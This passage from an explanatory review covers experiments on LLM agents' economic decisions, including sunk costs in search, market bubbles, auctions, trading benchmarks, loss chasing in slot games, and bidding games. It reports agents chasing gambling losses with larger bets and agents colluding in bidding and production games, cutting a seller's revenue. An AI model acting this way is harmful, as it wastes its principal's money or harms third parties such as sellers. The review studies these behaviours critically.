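The effect could be larger in a close decision. In the original task, prior spending multiplied the odds of investing by roughly six to eight. If it did the same for a project that Jev would otherwise be equally likely to accept or refuse, the probability of investing would rise from 50% to between 86% and 88%. Imperatrice and colleagues did not test close decisions, so this only illustrates why a small change in a probability near zero can be misleading.

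Some of the increase may also be reasonable. Earlier spending suggests that somebody once thought the project was promising, and a model with little other information might give that some weight.

Imperatrice and colleagues also note that earlier studies of language models had mixed results. He and Liu (2025) found little sensitivity to sunk costs, while Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found sunk-cost effects whose strength and even direction varied with the model and the conditions.

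### Ten steps down a dead end

An agent that works on a task for a long time also accumulates a record of its own searches and their results. It may keep following an unsuccessful approach even if nobody mentions money. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested this with questions about fictional people and organizations, which the agents could not answer from memory.

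One question is which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The route to the answer goes from the event to a delegation, then to the curator, Dagny Hollman, and finally to Cobalt Laboratories. Another route goes from the organizing committee through Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, which is unrelated to the answer.

Before the agent started, the researchers put ten invented searches along the wrong route into its context, each with the results the search tool would have returned. In a comparison condition, they used ten searches for unrelated documents, of about the same total length. The agent could then take twelve new search or reading steps. The researchers counted it as having switched if at least one search returned mostly documents from the productive route.

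With no history, all nine models in this comparison switched every time. The table shows how often they switched after each kind of history. The last column comes from a separate test in which a written summary described the same earlier work as either the agent's own or another assistant's. A positive number means the agent switched more often when the work was described as another assistant's.

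| Model | After unrelated steps | After dead-end steps | Drop in points (95% interval) | Effect of somebody else's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 93.3% | 6.7 (3.3 to 11.1) | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 7.5 (4.0 to 12.0) | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 8.0 (4.4 to 12.6) | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 15.0 (10.3 to 20.6) | 0.0 |
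| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% | 96.4% | 3.6 (0.9 to 7.2) | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 95.0% | 5.0 (2.1 to 9.0) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 (55.3 to 70.1) | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100.0% | 82.6% | 17.4 (12.4 to 23.4) | −3.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) | −0.5 |

A model counted as switching if it made even one productive search. Qwen3-Next therefore made no productive searches after the dead-end steps in about three-quarters of the cases. It already switched much less after two such steps. General ability does not explain the differences between models well, because Claude Opus 5 persisted more than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

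The experiment resembles a sunk-cost test because the agent cannot recover the steps it has already taken, yet they make it less likely to change course. Similarly, after ten searches for a discontinued bicycle part from the original manufacturer, an agent might keep looking for that part and miss a compatible one from another maker for $20.

But the agents did not have to decide whether an investment was worth continuing. The earlier steps had cost them nothing and did not reduce the twelve steps they had left. Nobody told them how likely either route was to succeed, so they could not know that the first was a dead end.

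An agent that has read about Ilsa Kalvane in the earlier steps also has an obvious name to search for next, while the unrelated documents provide no such lead. The prompt's instruction to continue from where it had left off, which came after the ten invented searches, encourages it to follow that lead. The agent may persist because of these names and instructions rather than any reluctance to waste past effort.

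The results on ownership support this explanation. In Staw's experiment, people escalated most when the failed choice was their own. Xiao and Yu detected no statistically significant difference in switching between the agent's own work and another assistant's in any model. Qwen3-Next switched less after another assistant's work, the opposite of the human pattern, but the difference fell just short of significance. A firm therefore can't expect an agent to drop a bad approach just because it took over the work from another agent.

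Invented steps may also affect an agent differently from steps it took itself. In an exploratory version, the agents did all the searching, but the search tool favoured the wrong route in the first five searches. Claude Opus 5 almost always continued to a sixth search and then switched in 85.4% of those cases. Qwen3-Next's main weakness was stopping too early. It reached a sixth search in only 25 of 200 trials, though it switched in 24 of them. Those 25 trials may have been unusual, so they do not show that Qwen3-Next abandons its own dead ends easily.

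### Accounts, roles and work histories

These results conflict less than they seem to, because each experiment presented the past differently. The prompts for gpt-oss-120B and Jev described earlier spending on a project with poor prospects, and this spending did not lead either model to continue. When o4-mini played the executive, it also had a personal financial interest in the failing division. In the search experiment, the past was a record of earlier work that suggested the next step. The four experiments also used different models, so a good result in one does not predict a good result in another.

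An agent that manages a real project may get information about the past from the firm's accounts, the role in its instructions and the log of its earlier work, and each source calls for a different precaution. The firm can leave earlier spending out of the prompt and give only the cost of finishing, the expected revenue and any penalty for stopping. It can also avoid giving the agent a character with a career or investments to protect.

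Work histories are harder to deal with because they contain useful findings as well as dead ends. One option is to have a second session look for alternatives without seeing the log, and compare its proposal with the first agent's plan. The search experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since every model found the productive route when it started without a history, but Xiao and Yu did not test the combination.

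A firm can also measure in dollars how much past spending affects its agent. It keeps the cost of finishing at $1 million and varies the expected revenue to find the lowest amount at which the agent continues, first with $1 million already spent and then with $9 million. If the agent requires at least $1 million of revenue in the first case but accepts $0.9 million in the second, the higher past spending has made it willing to lose up to $100,000 on finishing a project it would otherwise have stopped. This test covers the close decisions that the experiments on gpt-oss-120B and Jev left out. Using an invented project also reduces the chance that the agent recognizes a famous example.

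## Asset markets and contests for shared resources

A firm deciding whether to finish a product can compare one forecast with one cost. An agent buying a share has a harder problem, because its return also depends on what other traders will later pay for the share. Likewise, when several agents compete for a fixed prize, the payoff from each bid depends on the other bids.

### A share worth 14

In a standard laboratory market, traders hold cash and shares. Cash earns 5% interest per round, and each share pays a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability, or 0.70 on average. After the last round, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. Since 14 in cash also earns 0.70 per round, a share is worth

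0.70 / 0.05 = 14

in every round, and a price far above 14 is a bubble.

Suppose an agent buys a share for 20 with five rounds left and keeps it. With interest on the dividends, it ends with 17.87 on average, while 20 in cash would have grown to 25.53. If the agent instead sells the share after one round, buying at 20 earns more than holding cash when the next price is above 20 × 1.05 − 0.70 = 20.30. An agent that knows the share is worth 14 may therefore have a good reason to buy it at 20 if it expects others to pay more.

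Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran this market for 30 rounds with copies of six models, none newer than November 2024. Each market had 20 traders, who started with 100 in cash and four shares. They also ran 19 markets with people. They reported the average squared deviations of prices from 14, and the table gives the square roots, which show roughly how far off prices were.

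| Traders | Distance from 14 | Price path |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Well below 14, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
| All six models together | 2.4 | Close to 14 in two markets, a bubble in the third |
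| People | 20.7 | Large bubble |

In the mixed markets, four copies of each model traded with one another. Trading only moves cash and shares between agents, so the average final wealth, about 679, would have been the same without it. Mistral Large finished first with 690, a gain of 1.6% from trading, and Grok-2 finished last with 669, a loss of 1.5%.

Henning and colleagues concluded that language models trade in a "textbook-rational" way and rarely produce large bubbles. They presented the same conclusion in January 2026 at the American Economic Association session *Large Language Models in Experimental Economics*. Two larger experiments from April 2026 contradict that conclusion.

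### Bubbles among fourteen models

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models over 20 rounds with the same dividends and interest rate, and its prompt stated that the share was worth exactly 14. Prices still differed from that value by about 10 with GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and by about 5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They stayed within about 0.6 of it with DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B.

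Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each gave very different results in the two experiments. The distance was 4.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.3 for GPT-4o in one, compared with 0.7 and 0.9 in Henning and colleagues' markets. Differences in the wording or the number of rounds could explain this, as could chance. A few calm markets are therefore not enough to show that a model prices shares rationally.

The agents' forecasts help explain the bubbles. After a 10% price rise, the agents raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about 4 to 6 percentage points, although the share's value never changed. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors tend to.

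Ouyang and Sui also report a disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Agents were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above what they had paid, although the purchase price is a sunk cost and should not matter. But the researchers assigned a purchase price of 14 to the shares that agents received at the start, so a "gain" on those shares meant that they were overpriced, which is a good reason to sell. The effect shrank to 2 to 3 points when the researchers accounted for the agents' forecasts.

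Instructions about following trends changed the bubbles. The market figure was 22.3 when every agent was encouraged to follow trends, 17.0 without extra instructions, and 15.4 when every agent was discouraged from following them. Ouyang and Sui describe these figures as changes in the agents' reasoning, but the figures all share one baseline and are probably average prices. The researchers suggest that regulators could require such instructions. However, a single principal can change only its own agent, which may lose money if it ignores trends while its rivals follow them.

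### When the correct value is a bad forecast

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied this problem in a market where six agents only forecast prices and a formula does the trading:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

The dividend is 3 and the interest rate 5%, so the share is worth 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. An exact forecast earns 1,300 points, and one that misses by more than 7 earns nothing. Suppose five agents keep forecasting 70 and the sixth forecasts 60. The price is then about 67.9. The five miss by about 2 and earn almost 1,200 points each, while the sixth, whose forecast matches the share's value, misses by about 8 and earns nothing.

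Saxena and colleagues ran 50-round markets filled with copies of 15 models and compared them with six earlier markets with human traders. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.

| Traders | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 100% | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 |
| People | 83% | 790 |
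| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60–61 |
| Seven other models | 0% | 61–95 |

Reasoning did not always help. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles with its reasoning turned off. The researchers suggest that extrapolating a trend aggressively takes some ability, and that a still more capable model works out that the share is worth 60.

A market made up mostly of stable models can still form bubbles. Saxena and colleagues put six models in one market. Only two of the models formed bubbles on their own, but bubbles appeared in 52% of the mixed market's 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm period. This was the only such mixture they tested, so the rate may not apply to others.

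A further experiment placed one newer model, either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both newer models began by forecasting 60 and switched to following the trend when those forecasts earned too little. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually and earned 320 points per round, compared with 406 for the Qwen agents. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and earned 536, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents. Gemini 3 Flash served its principal better but made the market less stable, with bubbles forming in 6.1 rounds rather than the 9.2 with GPT-5 Mini.

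Gemini 3 Flash may have had an unfair advantage. It sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in its prompt, so it had probably learned about the experiment in training.

### Trades lost one cent at a time

A market can also fail because too few trades take place. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade occurs when one side accepts the other's best offer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reran a 1962 experiment of this kind with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each trader knew only their own reservation price, and these prices ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. In equilibrium, six trades take place at $2.00 and create total gains of $7.50.

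| Traders | Trades per round | Share of possible gains | Price deviation in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2–3.8 | 36–67% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3–5.4 | 58–83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5–6.2 | 79–91% | 11.7% |
| People (1962) | 5–7 | not reported | 3.5% |

Most agents improved the best offer one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 rarely accepted an offer until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed, and many rounds ended before that happened. For example, a buyer with a limit of $3.25 that can buy at $2.10 might keep raising its own bid by a cent, hoping to pay less. If the round ends before it buys, it misses a gain of $1.15. GPT-5.4 mini did best because its buyers often raised their bids by larger amounts.

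The size of the loss depends on when a round ends. Struski and colleagues allowed 300 turns, but in their published prompt they tell agents only that there is a limit, not what it is. With more turns, GPT-5.4 might have made most of the missing trades. Agents in real markets also often don't know how long an offer will last.

### Short trading records

Real shares have no known true value, so researchers usually compare trading agents with buying and holding the same assets. *StockBench* (2025) tested agents on four months of stock prices from after their training. Buying and holding returned 0.4%, while most agents did better and several returned more than 2%.

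A lead of about 2 percentage points over four months is weak evidence of skill. Suppose an agent has no skill and its annual return typically differs from the market's by 10 points in either direction. Over four months, the typical difference is

10 × √(4/12) = 5.8 points.

Even an agent that really beats the market by 5 percentage points a year would need about 16 years of results before its average lead was twice the statistical uncertainty.

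All the agents also had a smaller maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) than the buy-and-hold portfolio, which fell 15.2%. The best agents had drawdowns of between 11% and 14%, but a buy-and-hold portfolio with a fifth of its money in cash would have fallen only about 12%. Reasoning did not reliably help here either. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a drawdown of 14.9%, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary version.

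*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents often beat buying and holding in live markets, but that none did best on every asset. In its most striking result, an agent running on GPT-4.1 gained 40.8% on Tesla shares. That gain could easily be luck, since it comes from one volatile stock and was picked from many combinations of agents, models and assets.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested agents in a 50-day live trial in which they managed portfolios of stocks and positions in prediction markets, where people trade on future events. Success in one kind of market did not carry over to the other, and high scores on a general chatbot ranking did not predict good returns. Some of this inconsistency is probably due to chance, because the trial was short.

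### Betting after losses

A trader who has lost money may take larger risks to win it back, but the lost money is a sunk cost. If a slot machine returns an average of 90 cents per dollar, for example, raising the bet from $10 to $20 raises the expected loss from $1 to $2.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested six models for loss chasing in slot-machine games. In some games the models could vary their bets, and some prompts gave them a goal. After losses, five of the six models wrote about winning money back more often when they could vary their bets, by 4.8 to 17.7 percentage points. Four models did so more often after losses when they had a goal. In some responses, the model made recovering its original money the new goal and used this to justify a much larger bet.

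These figures count words rather than bets, and the researchers compiled the list of expressions from one Llama model's responses. A model that can vary its bets also has more reason to discuss recovering a loss. Still, a principal can easily prevent larger bets after a loss by using ordinary software to fix the stake.

### Dividing a budget over battlefields

In a Colonel Blotto contest, two players divide equal budgets over several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. Companies face a similar problem when they divide advertising budgets between regions. With nine units and three battlefields, an even split of 3, 3, 3 loses to 4, 4, 1, which wins the first two. But 4, 4, 1 loses to 5, 0, 4, which in turn loses to 0, 4, 5. A rival can beat any division they can predict, so in equilibrium players choose at random among many divisions.

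Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, held tournaments in which each entry divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and played every other entry once. They collected the human entries in autumn 2025. The largest tournament included 207 entries from people and 207 from 26 language models. Human entries won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for model entries, and took all of the top ten places.

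The models' divisions were easier to predict than people's. About 27% of the models' entries put more than 11 trips in only one state, usually by splitting the trips almost evenly, compared with 7% of people's entries. People most often concentrated on five states, in 48% of their entries. The winning entry was 2, 22, 3, 14, 22, 17, 15, 4, 1. Its two 22s beat the common choices of 20 and 21, and its small numbers could still win states where a rival had placed almost no trips.

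An even split is easy to beat. If an opponent makes 11 trips to eight states and 12 to the ninth, a player can make 4 trips to one of the 11-trip states and 12 to each of the others, winning seven states, tying one and losing one.

The overall result combines models with very different scores. With 414 entries, a perfect score was 413 points and the average had to be 206.5. The published scores imply averages of about 238 for people and 175 for models. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268, so these four did better than the average person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 178, and several small models scored below 100. The four best models had only 36 entries in total, so they had fewer chances than the 207 people to produce the winning score of 357.

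The requested answer format may also have hurt some models. It put the nine numbers before the explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to choose them before working anything out, while people could think until the deadline.

### Sharing in proportion to bids

Blotto gives each battlefield entirely to the higher bidder. Under the Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed for sharing network capacity, each agent pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the total. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at $2. If one bids x and the other y, the first earns

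2x / (x + y) − x.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2y = (x + y)², and with equal bids x = y = 0.50. In equilibrium, each agent gets half the resource, worth $1, and keeps $0.50 after paying its bid. If both bid $0.10, they get the same halves and keep $0.90 each. But either agent could then earn $1.21 in that round by alone raising its bid to about $0.35.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested this game with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round played selfishly and settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximize profit over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves. When agents were not told how long the game would last, their behaviour was unstable.

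In the cooperative version, two agents lowered their bids and approached the best joint result. Yao and colleagues attribute this largely to concern for fairness, but the prompt nearly dictated this behavior. It set low bids as the goal and contained both an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone and advice to match cooperative opponents and punish the others.

Cooperating also meant giving up some profit in the short term. In one round, an agent bid $0.10 while its rival bid $0.20, and it stayed at $0.10 because its profit had risen from $0.50 to $0.57. It could have earned about $0.94 by bidding $0.43 against the rival's $0.20. Bidding low made sense only if the rival would later do the same.

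With more than two agents, cooperation depended on seeing each rival's bid. When the agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically, although the total is all they need to calculate their profit. Yao and colleagues do not report agents persistently bidding above the equilibrium, but two agents bidding at the equilibrium already spend half of what their shares are worth.

In a companion game, two agents acted as firms and chose how much to produce, and each unit earned 15 minus the total quantity. The agents cooperated at 3.75 units each, below the equilibrium of 5. Near the end of the ten rounds, when there was little or no time left for retaliation, one agent raised its quantity to 4.5 and then to 5.25.

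When both bidders in the Kelly mechanism lower their bids to $0.10, the seller's revenue falls from $1.00 to $0.20. The two agents value the resource equally, so lower bids only move money from the seller to the bidders, and a seller would regard this cooperation as collusion.

Scarce resources can also be divided without bidding. At the January 2026 session of the American Economic Association, Manning, Rusak and Horton presented an experiment in which people described in their own words which roles they would like. A language model turned the descriptions into numerical utilities, which an allocation procedure used to assign the roles. When many people competed for the same roles, participants preferred these assignments to those from simpler methods.
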